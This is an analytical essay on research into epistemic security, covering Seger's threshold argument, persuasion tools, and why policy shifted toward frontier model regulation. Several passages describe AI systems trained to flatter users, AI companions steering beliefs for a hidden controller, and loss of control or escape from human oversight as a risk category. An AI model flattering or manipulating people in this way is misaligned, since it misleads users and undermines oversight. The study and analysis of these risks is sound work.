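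The remaining recommendations are about preparation. The report recommends monitoring how information moves through a society, including watching new platforms and following new stories that could undermine a common response, so that somebody would quickly notice an attack at a tense moment. It also recommends that governments learn systems mapping and red-teaming, and that officials know suitable experts before a crisis, such as fact-checking journalists and psychologists who study how people form beliefs. Finally, it calls for permanent research groups and training programmes, because the people with these skills are scattered across professions and often have little time to spare for a crisis.

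Much of this list recommends more research of the kind the Cambridge group does, as researchers' recommendations often do. There is a reason to do such work in advance, because a fast epidemic would leave no time to find experts such as psychologists. But the list doesn't rank its recommendations or estimate what they would cost or achieve. It also mentions no duties for the developers of AI models, although the group had started from advances in machine learning, and Brundage and colleagues had asked AI researchers to assess risks before publishing. The group's advice is instead about fact-checking, expert networks and public trust.

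The report warns governments not to treat epistemic threats as a "laundry list" with a narrow fix for each, because societies often suffer from several connected problems and a cure for one can make another worse. For this reason, it gives mapping more space than anything else on its list, including a longer discussion at the end.

Fines for poor fact-checking could have the kind of effect the workshop participants worried about. A national newspaper can hire two more fact-checkers. A local radio station that can't afford them might stop reporting news, and its listeners might turn to anonymous online accounts, which regulators can't trace and fine. The average quality of licensed news would then rise, even though people in that town were getting worse information. The liar's dividend that Chesney and Citron described is a similar trap.

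A map would help someone notice the loss at the local radio station, but it would not be enough to decide whether to go ahead with the fines. It would show that loss and the improvement at the national newspaper, but not the size of either. To compare them, someone would have to find out how many stations would close and where their listeners would go. There is also no natural point at which to stop adding to the map, so a minister who waited for a complete map of a country's information would never act, even though inaction also has side effects.

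### Scenarios as predictions

In 2020 Seger and colleagues called their scenarios "hypothetical yet plausible". In 2026, writing about workshops from 2025, Seger went further, saying that similar approaches by the authors had "previously been predictive" because they had anticipated communication failures during Covid-19 and events resembling the Southport riots. Those riots began in north-west England in July 2024, after false stories spread about who had carried out a violent attack in the town.

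The claim about Covid-19 depends on when the group wrote the health scenario. The three workshops that CSER recorded took place at least eleven months before the first reports of the disease from Wuhan. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* for April to September 2019 lists workshops on AI, climate change and biosecurity, but no further one on epistemic security. The group therefore most likely wrote the scenario in the winter of 2018 to 2019.

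It isn't certain, however. CSER's entries for those three workshops mention no scenarios and name the Turing Institute as co-organiser, whereas the account of the six scenarios names Dstl, so there may have been a separate, later set of sessions. The authors also published seven months into the pandemic, when they could have sharpened a scenario with what they had just seen. A dated copy of the map would make the claim easy to settle.

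Even if the scenario came first, it was not a bold forecast, because many people expected a pandemic. That same winter, a parliamentary group set up by students whom CSER researchers had mentored held a meeting on whether Britain was prepared for one. The Nigerian boycott had shown fifteen years earlier that rumours could stop a vaccination campaign. Other scenarios also had recent precedents. Russia had run a state campaign around the American election of 2016, and in 2017 Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country after years of anti-Muslim propaganda on Facebook. If Seger was thinking of the ethnic cleansing scenario when she mentioned Southport, the match is loose, because although the rioters also attacked a minority over a false story, the scale was much smaller.

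The six scenarios had no dates or probabilities, so nothing that happened could have counted against them, which makes it hard to credit them for coming true. Even if no financial crisis occurs for thirty years, the economic collapse scenario will be as plausible as it was in 2018. In a fair test, the participants would write down beforehand which messages would fail and with which groups, and someone else would then count the misses as well as the hits.

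Detail can also mislead. Every added step makes a scenario less likely, but a clear chain of events tends to feel likely because it is easy to picture. If a crisis requires five events in turn, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following the one before, the whole sequence happens about a third of the time. At 50 per cent each, it happens about three times in a hundred.

The choice of participants also affects what a workshop finds. These participants had an interest in false information or related subjects, and the organisers asked them about information, so they were unlikely to conclude that the main problem in an epidemic was a shortage of hospital beds. The same four themes appeared in all sorts of crises, which is some evidence that the themes matter, but the evidence would be stronger if people from hospitals, banks and police forces had raised them without prompting.

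Seger's 2026 abstract says that red-teaming and scenario mapping serve "to predict scenarios and test interventions". A workshop can't test an intervention the way a trial tests a drug. The participants add a yellow mark to the map and argue about what would follow, and they may all be wrong for the same reason. But they can find mistakes that are easy to fix. For example, they can see that a ministry should have the radio station's telephone number without estimating how likely a scenario is. If the same gap appears in an epidemic and in a bank run, closing it is probably worth the small effort. In 2020, CSER said the report was unlikely to have come close to a solution for managing false information on the scale of the pandemic.

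### Who decides what is reliable

Some of the recommendations require someone to have the power to judge information or publishers. If a state punishes people for knowingly spreading false information, someone has to rule on what is false and what the accused knew, and certifying publishers requires someone who can withdraw a certificate. CSER addressed its advice to governments or "other guardians" of reliable information, and a critic may reasonably ask who appoints these guardians.

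The risk is greatest at the start of a crisis, when officials know least. In January 2020 police in Wuhan made a doctor, Li Wenliang, sign a statement that he had made false comments, because he had warned colleagues about a new disease. Courts and newspapers would make this harder in a democracy, but officials there can also be confidently wrong about a new disease. CSER recognised this danger and lists the muzzling of important sources, alongside inaccurate information, among the causes of lost trust in health authorities during the pandemic.

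Andrew Buzzell, a philosopher who studied under Rini, collects several forms of the objection in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security* (2023), which is about states that defend their populations against information warfare. Waltzman had called this defence cognitive security. Some people think any such action at home is illiberal. Others think it is paternalist, meaning that it overrides people's own judgement for their supposed good. Buzzell discusses the paternalism charge at length and largely rejects it.

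Buzzell also describes an objection about knowledge, which seems harder to answer. Liberal societies let people argue freely partly because "we don't know in advance what information is valuable". An authority that filters claims must already know roughly what the argument was supposed to find out. He adds that hostile campaigns now often aim to encourage distrust and division more than to spread a particular lie. The results can be hard to tell from legitimate scepticism and ordinary disagreement, so a defence against these campaigns may suppress those too.

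This difficulty arises in colouring a map of the polio boycott. A federal official would probably have coloured Datti Ahmed red for his part in it. Many of his supporters would have coloured him blue, as a doctor protecting children from a dangerous product, and the drug companies red. If he sincerely believed what he said, he was a blunderer in the 2020 report's terms and has no colour. Somebody has to choose the colours before drawing the map, so the map can't be used to decide among these views.

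That choice matters more when the problem is treated as one of security, because security agencies look for enemies and often work quickly and in secret. Those methods suit an attack on a power station better than a public disagreement about a vaccine. For example, the proposed monitoring of new stories that might undermine a common response would be ordinary social science if a university did it openly, but an intelligence agency doing the same work would be watching what citizens say about their government, which Brundage and colleagues described as one of the threats to political security.

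Seger and colleagues wrote that judgements about which information is reliable, and which matters for a decision, usually benefit from the input of "diverse communities and interest groups". CSER's account adds that anyone who wants to boost reliable information must deal directly with people's different views of what makes information true and useful, and develop tools that work within and across communities. On this view, official endorsement is a poor tool when the people who need the information don't trust officials.

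The philosophy paper *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers* supports this approach for a different reason. Citizens get most of their knowledge through intermediaries, and the paper argues for letting human intermediaries contest one another's claims. It argues that a centralised system risks harming these human intermediaries if it relies on law and treats AI as a better intermediary than people.

The reply works better for the recommendation on signal boosting than for the one on punishment. Several groups can each recommend the sources they trust without anyone losing. A court can hear from many communities, but it must still either fine the publisher or not, and the people who disagree have to live with the ruling. The reply also takes time. The Nigerian committees included doctors and clerics, much as the 2020 report would advise, and Kano still held out for about a year.

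Standards for process can reduce the problem. A regulator can check whether a newspaper called the hospital before printing a story without forming its own opinion about the disease. Democracies already accept such rules and some that go further. British broadcasters must report news with due accuracy and due impartiality, and a regulator can fine them if they don't. The objection is therefore a poor reason to reject all rules, but it is much stronger against rules that cover what private citizens say, or that take effect during an emergency, before anyone has had time to check whether the official view is right.

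Buzzell prefers addressing the causes of the trouble to filtering the results, partly because filtering is too slow. In October 2023, reports of an Israeli attack on a hospital in Gaza spread worldwide within hours and led to protests, violence and the cancellation of a summit. Buzzell wrote that days later it was still unclear what had happened, and that many people rejected the evidence because they rejected its sources. Fact-checks and labels came too late to help. He compares the information people share to a natural environment, and suggests that governments should work out what keeps it healthy before deciding which individual items are pollution.

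Treating causes is attractive, but it requires an account of health that nobody has. Buzzell cites the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who said in 1992 that nobody could yet describe a marketplace of ideas that worked well. Buzzell expects any answer to stay tentative and open to public argument. He also accepts that treating causes may involve more interference than removing posts. For instance, it might turn out that a privately owned system should be public, or that too much passes through a few companies. Breaking up a platform is a far bigger step than labeling a post, but it doesn't require an official to decide whether a particular doctor is telling the truth.

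## The argument that poor collective judgement is a catastrophic risk, 2020 to 2023

After the 2020 report, its first author, Elizabeth Seger, tried to show that poor collective judgement is one of the dangers that could kill millions of people or end civilisation. She treated part of this as an open question. According to CSER's *Elizabeth Seger*, she aimed as a researcher at GovAI to identify the threats AI poses to knowledge and find out whether they create or worsen paths to existential catastrophe.

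She developed the case in an essay for the BBC in 2021, which the Kenyan newspaper The Star republished a year later, then in a magazine article in December 2022 and a paper for the Stanford Existential Risks Conference in 2023. Put together as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. A society can contain some of the worst dangers only if a great many people act together, and in time.
2. In a democracy, they will do so only if enough of them believe that the danger is real and the remedy works, and trust whoever proposes it.
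3. How many people come to believe this depends on the society's epistemic security as well as on the quality of the remedy.
4. There is therefore a threshold level of epistemic security, below which a society can't prepare for the dangers it faces or respond to them well.
5. The threshold rises as the dangers grow.
6. Nothing guarantees that epistemic security will rise with it.
7. So a society can fall below the threshold even if its epistemic security never gets worse, and people who work on global catastrophes should make epistemic security a priority.

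The BBC essay already contains the first three premises, with the Covid-19 vaccines as the main example. Seger wrote that safe vaccines are not enough if people don't believe in them or in those who offer them. The 2023 paper added the threshold. The last step is the largest inference, because a society could be below the threshold and still have better uses for its money, for instance if nobody knew how to raise its epistemic security.

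### What a secure society needs

In the 2022 article, Seger asks readers to imagine getting a text message that warns of a likely nuclear strike on the nearest city. Tension between the nuclear powers has been in the news for months, so the warning is plausible. But the reader knows that many of the frightened accounts on social media are bots, and can't tell whether the message is real.

The example separates three things that Seger thinks an epistemically secure society needs. *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, an account of the 2023 conference by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), lists them as accessible information, a safe information environment and sensitive recipients. The person with the phone has access, since the warning arrived, but the environment is unsafe because false messages circulate among the true ones. The person also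 lacks sensitivity, which is the ability to tell the true messages from the false.

The last two depend on each other. As an invented example, suppose people believe 90 per cent of the true reports they see and 10 per cent of the false ones. If nine reports in ten are true, about 99 per cent of the reports they believe will be true. If only one in ten is true, the figure drops to half, although nobody has become more gullible. A country can therefore get by with careless readers while false reports are rare, and discover how careless they are only when false reports become common.

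Sensitivity also differs from scepticism, because someone who rejects every report will ignore real warnings as well as hoaxes. Seger thought that modern societies do well on access and badly on sensitivity, partly because people use shortcuts that are easy to exploit. For example, people are more likely to believe a claim that many others seem to believe, so a few thousand bots can make a claim more convincing without offering any evidence.

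### Failed response and manufactured panic

Poor collective judgement can lead to disaster when it keeps people from dealing with a real danger. People who have heard conflicting reports reach conflicting conclusions, and some no longer listen to the experts who could settle the matter. The failure may also begin before the crisis, because governments have to notice a danger to prevent it. Seger suggests that someone could spread alarm about nuclear war to distract attention from something else.

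A disaster can also begin without any real danger. In November 2017, two men had a row on an Underground platform at Oxford Circus in London. The terrorist threat level was "severe" and the area was full of Christmas shoppers. False reports of gunshots spread on Twitter, and people stampeded. Nobody planned the panic, but Seger points out that someone who deliberately caused one could do far more harm.

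She thought financial markets were especially exposed, and in 2026 Seger opened an article with an imagined bank run that starts amid false reports and deepfakes. The false belief behind a bank run, unlike one that starts a stampede, can become true. A sound bank lends out most of its deposits, so it may fail if enough customers think it is failing and demand their money at once.

These two kinds of disaster call for opposite habits. People who obey every alert would respond well to a real missile but badly to a hoax, and those who wait for confirmation would do the reverse. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly sent a missile warning to phones across the state and took 38 minutes to send a correction the same way. A campaign to increase public trust in alerts would have made that false alarm more harmful. This is a good reason to aim for sensitivity rather than trust, although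 sensitivity is harder to teach.

The panic examples are weaker evidence of a global catastrophic risk. A stampede is local, and governments have long experience of stopping bank runs. Panic could be catastrophic if it reached people with nuclear weapons, but the outcome would then depend much more on the judgement of a few officers and leaders than on the sensitivity of the general public.

### A rising threshold

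In the BBC essay, Seger wrote that it was becoming harder to keep everyone well informed. That is difficult to prove, and the essay itself quotes a similar complaint from 1255, by the Dominican friar Vincent of Beauvais, about "the multitude of books" and the shortness of time. By December 2022 her view was more mixed, and she wrote that good information was easier to get than ever and that the world was in this respect more epistemically secure than before.

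In the 2023 paper, Seger no longer relied on the claim that epistemic security was declining. She argued that it should be a priority because societies need more of it than they used to, rather than because its present state was especially bad or the threats to it would get much worse. On this view, a level of epistemic security that was once adequate can become inadequate even if it never falls.

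Vaccination is a simple example of how this could happen, though the example is not Seger's. Suppose each infected person would infect R others if nobody were immune. If a share v of the population is immune and people mix evenly, each case infects only R × (1 − v) others. The epidemic shrinks when that number is below one, that is, when v is greater than 1 − 1/R. With a perfect vaccine, the share of people who accept it must also be greater than 1 − 1/R.

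The share is 60 per cent at R = 2.5 and about 83 per cent at R = 6. A society that can persuade 70 per cent of its people will therefore stop the first disease, because each case leads to 0.75 new ones, but not the second, because each case leads to 1.8. Its people are no more gullible when facing the second disease. Even if the society had improved in the meantime and could persuade 80 per cent, it would still fail to stop the second disease.

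The example also shows why averages can mislead. Suppose the 70 per cent is an average across two communities that rarely meet. Two-thirds of the people live in the first, where 95 per cent accept the vaccine, and a third live in the second, where 20 per cent do. Even at R = 2.5, each case in the second community leads to two more, so the disease spreads there. Kano was in something like this position in 2003. A national campaign that raised acceptance in the first community from 95 to 99 per cent would improve the average but do almost nothing to stop the outbreak in the second.

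The arithmetic proves only that a steady level of collective judgement can become too low. Whether it will depends on premise 5, and some dangers have become easier to handle. Seger herself noted that vaccines have wiped out terrible diseases and that a rocket or two might now deflect an asteroid. Her best defence is that a society needs enough collective judgement to handle the most demanding danger it faces, so ending an easier one doesn't lower the requirement. Eradicating smallpox made the world safer, but an epidemic of an engineered virus would still require just as much public cooperation. If technology keeps adding dangers, the requirement can stay level or rise, but it will fall only when somebody deals with the hardest one.

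The example also wrongly equates persuasion with epistemic security. People may refuse a vaccine because the clinic is two hours away, or accept it because a pop star did. A society that reached 85 per cent through clever advertising would beat the second disease but remain just as easy to mislead about the next one.

### How AI might lead from bad judgement to catastrophe

Seger's threshold would rise even if AI had no effect on what people believe. Clarke and Whittlestone gave AI a larger role in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022). They listed five things AI might change for a very long time: science, cooperation, power, values, and the processes by which societies learn and solve problems. They expected AI to write and select more of what people read.

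Clarke and Whittlestone worried that if many groups had good tools for persuasion, each could use them to keep its own members, until the world had split into communities that hardly talked to one another. This could happen without any group lying. As people became aware of the tools, they might also trust every source less, including the reliable ones. Clarke and Whittlestone then imagined a pandemic more virulent than Covid-19, in which groups spread false claims for their own ends and sick people overwhelmed the health services.

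Clarke and Whittlestone wrote nearly as much about AI's benefits as about its harms. Researchers had used machine learning to predict how Zika and Covid-19 would spread, and AI might help a laboratory prove to outsiders that its work was safe. If such tools improved judgement more than persuasion tools harmed it, AI would help a society stay above Seger's threshold. They left open which effect would be larger.

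In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI could raise existential risk without becoming as capable as a human. They chose to say little about its benefits. Their argument starts with recommendation systems, which favour angry and divisive material because it holds attention and so sells advertising. In their account, voters become more polarised and their representatives refuse to compromise, so laws to deal with serious dangers of any kind fail to pass.

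Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen went through the dangers one by one. For pandemics and climate change, false information has a direct effect, because millions of people have to change what they do. For asteroids and supervolcanoes, they expected no significant effect beyond the general damage to politics. They named nuclear war as a danger that public action can affect, but their discussion of it was about arms races and cyberattacks, and their discussion of advanced AI was about developers who cut corners in a race. They therefore described fairly well how public belief affects two of the dangers, but only sketched this for the others. They called the whole argument a hypothesis and did not estimate the strength of any link in it.

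### Persuasion tools

Five weeks after the 2020 report came out, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published *Persuasion Tools* (2020), which described a similar danger with a different outcome. The danger came from software that helps someone change other people's minds. Some of it already existed, such as the analysis political campaigns use to test their messages. He expected chatbots that persuade people directly and "coaches" that advise a user on what to say to a particular target.

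Kokotajlo expected slow progress in the tools, some progress in defences, and a modest decline in how well people reason together, rather than a world gone mad. But small advantages can add up when ideas spread from person to person. If a tool makes one ideology spread 10 per cent more than its rivals in each round, then after 25 rounds its following will have grown about elevenfold relative to theirs. He also expected people to use the tools on themselves, to stay faithful to what they already believed. He first predicted fewer and stronger ideologies. A reader replied that the number might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and he accepted the point.

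In 2021, Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the evaluation organisation METR, wrote a longer analysis that drew heavily on the researcher Carl Shulman's ideas. She was sceptical about much of the existing alarm. She thought that the evidence that propaganda and social media change minds was mixed, that humans should have evolved some resistance to manipulation by strangers, and that people who worried about epistemic decline had usually been wrong.

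Barnes thought that people change their minds through long contact with someone they like. Friends and partners probably influence opinions far more than advertisements do. A propagandist can't supply every citizen with a friend, but AI could remove that limit. She imagined an AI companion that a person talks to for months and that influences them about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, while somebody else controls its opinions.

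Barnes also explained how this could happen without a propagandist. A company can train a system to be persuasive by asking users whether they found an answer convincing, but training it to be correct requires experts to check the answers. Asking users is much cheaper, so a company that only wants satisfied customers may end up with a product that tells them what they want to hear. One reader thought Barnes had focused too much on exotic companions, and that cheaper censorship and somewhat better propaganda would be dangerous enough.

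In Seger's argument, the catastrophe is an epidemic or a war, and poor judgement lets it happen. In the worst cases that Barnes and Kokotajlo describe, the lasting harm is to judgement itself. People might end up in closed communities, or under a government whose influence nobody can reason their way out of, and so lose the ability to discover that they were wrong. These cases provide a mechanism for permanent damage, which Herbert Lin's warning about a "global information dystopia" lacked. But the mechanism depends on AI becoming much more persuasive relative to people's defences, whereas Seger's threshold argument would hold even if persuasion never improved.

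Barnes guessed that persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Kokotajlo put the chance that persuasion was the more important problem at 5 per cent. They offered these numbers as rough judgements, and Barnes thought that work on making AI systems honest would help with both problems.

### Ranking a general factor against particular risks

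CISAC reports that after the 2023 conference Trond Undheim, one of its organisers, called epistemic security a "fix all" strategy and suggested that humanity might invest heavily in it. That ought to make a donor suspicious, because one could say the same of education, honest government or peace. Each affects nearly every danger, so each could be given some credit for preventing all of them, which doesn't help anyone decide what to fund.

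The comparison is possible in principle, though, by multiplying the size of each risk by the fraction a programme would remove and adding the results. Toby Ord's estimate of total risk over the next century, about one in six, includes one in ten from AI whose goals diverge from human values and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme to improve public judgement removed 1 per cent of every risk and a vaccine programme removed 5 per cent of the risk from engineered pandemics. Each would lower the total by about 0.17 percentage points.

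If public judgement has no effect on the danger from AI, the tie breaks, and the general programme would remove only about 0.07 points, because AI accounts for most of Ord's total. On his figures, the rank of epistemic security depends heavily on this question and very little on climate change or nuclear war, although the ways public belief affects those two risks have had more attention. Dafoe argued in 2020 that democracies which deliberate badly would govern AI badly. That may be true, but a few companies and officials who pay little attention to the public might make the decisions instead.

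Koehler and Harris's *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* presents the mathematician's framework for extinction risk, which favours general capacities. To cause extinction, a disaster has to start, then grow, then overcome whatever would have let some people survive. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances at each stage, so cutting any of them by a fifth cuts the whole by a fifth. Much of the benefit of epistemic security comes at the middle stage, where a society notices an outbreak and keeps it small. It would also help against unforeseen dangers. No one could have started work on a Covid-19 vaccine in 2018, but a country could have been better at agreeing on what to do about a new disease.

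This is a good reason to spend something on epistemic security, but not to rank it highly until somebody shows that a particular programme would remove even 1 per cent of the risk. Seger's threshold doesn't provide that figure.

### Replacing agreement with force or technology

Premise 2 is that people in a democracy must believe in a remedy before enough of them will act. A government could instead order them to act, but Seger argued in the BBC essay that few democratic governments would make a vaccine compulsory. Austria did so for adults in February 2022, after large protests. It suspended the law in March, before anyone had to pay a fine, and repealed it that summer. The government said the Omicron variant no longer justified compulsion, so resistance may not have been what defeated the law, but the episode suggests that compulsion is hard to keep up when the case for it becomes less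 clear.

Compulsion can still help where persuasion falls short. In the vaccine example, the society that persuades 70 per cent needs another 13 per cent or so to stop the second disease. If most of those who refuse are merely reluctant, a small fine might be enough. If they believe the vaccine will sterilise their children, a small fine won't be enough and may confirm their suspicions.

The better reply is that force still depends on the judgement of the people who give the orders. They have to be right, and the more power they have, the fewer people can correct them. In January 2020, the police in Wuhan had all the authority they needed, and they used it to silence Li Wenliang, whose warning was accurate. The harm can also be longer-term. Stedman (2026) warns in *Everything's Security and No One is Secure* that security is said to take priority over democracy in emergencies, and that deference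 to it can help destroy democracy.

Technology is a stronger substitute. If a space agency can deflect an asteroid, the public doesn't have to believe in the threat, as long as somebody pays for the rocket. The same holds to some extent for disease. If better ventilation in schools and offices cut R from 6 to 3, the share of people who must accept a perfect vaccine would fall from 83 to 67 per cent, and the society that persuades 70 per cent would then succeed. Building owners would have to agree to the work, but there are far fewer of them than patients.

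Better technology can sometimes be necessary as well as a substitute for trust. If a vaccine protects only 80 per cent of those who take it, then at R = 6 the share of people who must take it is 83 divided by 80, or 104 per cent, which no amount of trust could achieve. At 95 per cent protection, the required share is 88 per cent, which is difficult but possible. A health ministry with the less protective vaccine should spend its next pound on improving it rather than on a campaign against rumours.

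Seger can reply that somebody has to see the danger early enough to build the technology, and a legislature then has to fund it. That seems right, but it narrows the claim, because for some dangers it is the judgement of a few thousand scientists, officials and politicians that matters. Protecting their judgement may require different measures from helping the wider public, and good advice to ministers might matter more than media literacy lessons.

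### Measuring the threshold

If people could identify the threshold only from outcomes, no outcome could count against the theory. They could say that a country that handled an epidemic well had been above the threshold and that one that handled it badly had been below it. A country might also fail because it had too few hospital beds, and an observer looking for epistemic failure would probably still find some.

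Researchers have begun to measure epistemic security. Labarre (2025), in *Epistemic Vulnerability*, argues that scholars have mostly studied such problems one at a time, and builds an index of how weak a country's news environment is as a whole. An index like this could show whether one country is worse off than another, but not how much epistemic security is enough, since that depends on the danger as well as on the country. In 2022, Clarke and Whittlestone had asked for a different kind of data, on how far an AI system helps its users rather than persuading them.

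The best reply is to give up the single number and work from particular dangers, for which one can sometimes calculate in advance how many people have to act, as with the vaccine. In a bank run, a bank that can quickly raise cash worth 15 per cent of its deposits can survive a rumour that makes customers holding 10 per cent withdraw their money, but will need help if those holding 20 per cent do so. Researchers could then run a drill to test how many people believe a warning or a correction, and compare the result with the calculated threshold before any crisis. This would give the theory the falsifiable prediction it needs.

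That would make premise 4 defensible for some dangers but weaken premise 5. Separate thresholds for epidemics and bank runs have no common unit, so nobody can average them to show that the overall requirement has risen. Seger would have to show that the requirement has risen for particular dangers, which might be fairly easy for a new disease. Nobody can show this for advanced AI, where it isn't even clear whether a few hundred people or several hundred million have to agree.

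## Why the research shrank after 2021

By the time Seger presented the threshold argument in 2023, most of the people who had written about damaged public judgement alongside her were publishing on other subjects. The work continued, but it now depended largely on Seger, who was spending most of her time on something else.

### How far the work shrank

A count of everything that CSER, GovAI and AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a programme partly run by CSER, have published since 2018 would be the best measure, but shorter lists give a rough one. AI:FAR's list *Safety, security and risk* presents nine papers from 2022 to 2024. None has a title about epistemic security, misinformation or public judgement, and four are about ways of evaluating AI models or their risks. The programme also reports work on synthetic media and manipulation, and Giulio Corsi, who co-wrote one of the nine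 papers, studied how AI-generated images spread on X, formerly Twitter. The list therefore leaves out some of the members' work, but it shows which papers they chose to represent their work on risk.

One of the nine, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), is about testing models for dangerous abilities. CSER lists Avin, Dafoe, Kokotajlo and Whittlestone among its authors. Between 2018 and 2022, all four had written about AI and damage to shared belief. Of the titles on Avin's CSER page, only the 2020 report is about epistemic security. Avin also co-wrote a report on governing AI through control of computing power, and in May 2024 he joined the British government's AI Safety Institute on secondment.

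Seger continued working on the subject for longer. CSER described her job at GovAI as an extension of the 2020 project. In October 2023 she was leading three strands of research there, on epistemic security, the democratisation of AI and the sharing of AI models, according to Battle of Ideas' *Dr Elizabeth Seger*. But the three publications featured on her GovAI page are about open-sourcing, democratisation and American AI policy.

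In an interview recorded a week before the British government's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, Elizabeth Seger said that most of her life was "taken up with follow-up" on a report she had just published with 25 co-authors (Filan, 2023). The report was on whether companies should release their most capable models for anyone to copy. When Filan asked for the most important open questions in AI governance, Seger named the control of computing power, the sharing of models and the design of international institutions, but not epistemic security, although she was leading GovAI's work on it.

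The other subjects weren't wholly separate from epistemic security. Seger told Filan that democratic decisions about AI need an informed public, and that ChatGPT had helped inform people by showing many of them what the technology could and couldn't do. By February 2024 she had left for Demos, a British think tank concerned with democracy, according to the Carnegie Council.

A project with six authors and three institutional backers had become part of one person's job. The decline was steep, but there was little research to begin with. There was one long report in 2020 and a few articles in the following years, so one more paper would change any percentage a great deal. A better sign of the decline is that the 2020 report had no sequel on the same scale for several years, while work on testing and regulating models attracted dozens of co-authors.

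### What policy-makers kept in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for the developers of the most capable AI models. Its 24 authors included Avin, Whittlestone and Brundage. Developers would have to assess each model for dangers, let outside experts examine it, and restrict or cancel its release if the danger was too great. The rules would cover models that could do severe harm "resulting from intentional misuse or accident". Zwetsloot and Dafoe had objected in 2019 to this division into misuse and accident, which leaves no place for structural risk.

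The 2023 proposal still treated disinformation as a risk from AI models. Anderljung and colleagues listed the ability to produce and spread persuasive falsehoods tailored to each reader, alongside help with weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control. But they confined the rules to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can adapt to many tasks. They excluded narrower systems, such as the software that recommends internet videos. In 2020, Seger and colleagues had blamed recommendation algorithms for much of the difficulty people have in judging sources. Under the proposal, a regulator could act against a model that wrote a false story but not against the recommendation system that spread it.

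The authors knew that this was incomplete. In one short passage they wrote that "simply understanding capabilities is not enough", and that regulators must keep mapping how capabilities interact with institutions and incentives. This resembles the systems mapping in the 2020 report, which Avin also co-wrote. They also acknowledged that their proposal would not address many harms, and asked governments to deal with those in other ways.

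The British government made a similar choice for the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Its document *AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the main agenda to misuse and loss of control (the danger that advanced systems act against human intentions). It counted misinformation among the "wider societal risks", along with bias and mass automation, and said existing international and national processes were best placed to deal with them.

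The discussion at Bletchley went beyond that agenda. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired a session on AI's effects on society, including the disruption of elections. The UK government's summary says that frontier AI already poses societal risks that are "an existential threat to democracy". The government's chair's statement called misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, but also recorded the concern about democracy.

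A week before the summit, the UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* had also made much of the epistemic security argument. Its first item under societal harms is "Degradation of the information environment". The paper warns that people and institutions may make bad decisions based on misleading information, and may also lose trust in what is true. Like Seger and colleagues, it partly blames information overload and the attention economy, and it lists worse public health crises among the possible results. It adds that AI-written answers in search engines may draw readers away from the news sites that expose false stories, a mechanism that workshop participants could hardly have foreseen in 2018.

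Officials therefore kept the subject but divided it among three categories of risk. The paper treats accidental damage to the information environment as a societal harm, deliberate disinformation as misuse, and manipulation by AI systems as a step towards loss of control. This makes it easier to give each problem to a specialist, but harder to see how the problems affect one another. For example, a forged recording counts as misuse, while the doubt it casts on genuine recordings counts as a societal harm.

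### Owners and tests

A regulator can order the company that owns a model to test it, fine the company for refusing, or forbid a release. But nobody owns a society's beliefs, so a regulator can't order anyone to restore trust between, for example, northern Nigeria and the federal government.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) sorts the large-scale risks of AI by who is accountable, starting with harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible, and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe on this point. Its example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. The difference in accountability matters for policy. Critch and Russell could suggest fairly ordinary measures for single companies, such as audits and reports on their use of computing power. For harms that arise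 between companies, they said that humanity would eventually need institutions able to monitor how computing systems interact across the world, which would be much harder to achieve.

This shows that rules are easier to write for models than for the information environment. Researchers plausibly chose to study models for this reason, though this is an inference, based on Anderljung and colleagues building their proposal around duties for developers. It can't be the whole explanation, because parts of the information environment do have owners. The 2020 report recommended fines for careless news organisations and penalties for people who knowingly spread falsehoods. Britain's Online Safety Act, which became law six days before the Bletchley summit, puts duties on social media companies and makes it a crime to send a message one knows to be false with the intention of causing "non-trivial psychological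 or physical harm". The lack of an owner explains more in a case like Kano, where much of the problem was a justified grievance against a drug company.

Models are also easier to test than societies. A laboratory can ask a model for help with a weapon a thousand times, count the useful answers, and repeat the test on next year's model, but it can't repeat an epidemic to test a country again. Anderljung and colleagues wanted evaluations that were objective, cheap, automatic and the same for every model. Researchers can also publish a clear result from such tests within months. The growth of this work is documented, but the evidence that testability attracted people to it is only suggestive.

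A model's influence on people is harder to test than its knowledge of chemistry, though researchers later measured how well models persuade. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that the same writing skill that helps a company draft internal messages also helps a propagandist write lies. The harm may depend almost entirely on circumstances the developer can't see while building the model.

They also proposed calling a capability dangerous only if access to the model makes the risk significantly higher than it would be without the model. This rule is sensible for weapons, because a model adds little by reciting a recipe that is already in every library. But it works badly for slow damage with many contributors. Suppose, with invented figures, that fifty models each raise the number of false stories in circulation by 1 per cent. A regulator who examined each model separately would probably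 find no significant increase and approve all fifty, though together they would raise the number by at least half. A group that relies on tests of single models will therefore tend to miss the kind of harm that Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural, even if every test is accurate.

### Dangers that seemed nearer

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Seger told Filan that the work had become very stressful "because suddenly everyone's paying attention". Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous enough to need regulation.

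These statements document that fast progress drew attention to frontier models, but they don't explain why epistemic security failed to benefit. The same models made convincing false text almost free to produce, which might have been expected to cause a surge of interest in the subject. The likely reason it didn't is that people who worry about catastrophe rank dangers by their worst case. A model that helps someone make a new virus could lead to sudden mass death, while damage to public judgement would more likely be gradual and would kill people only if some other disaster occurred.

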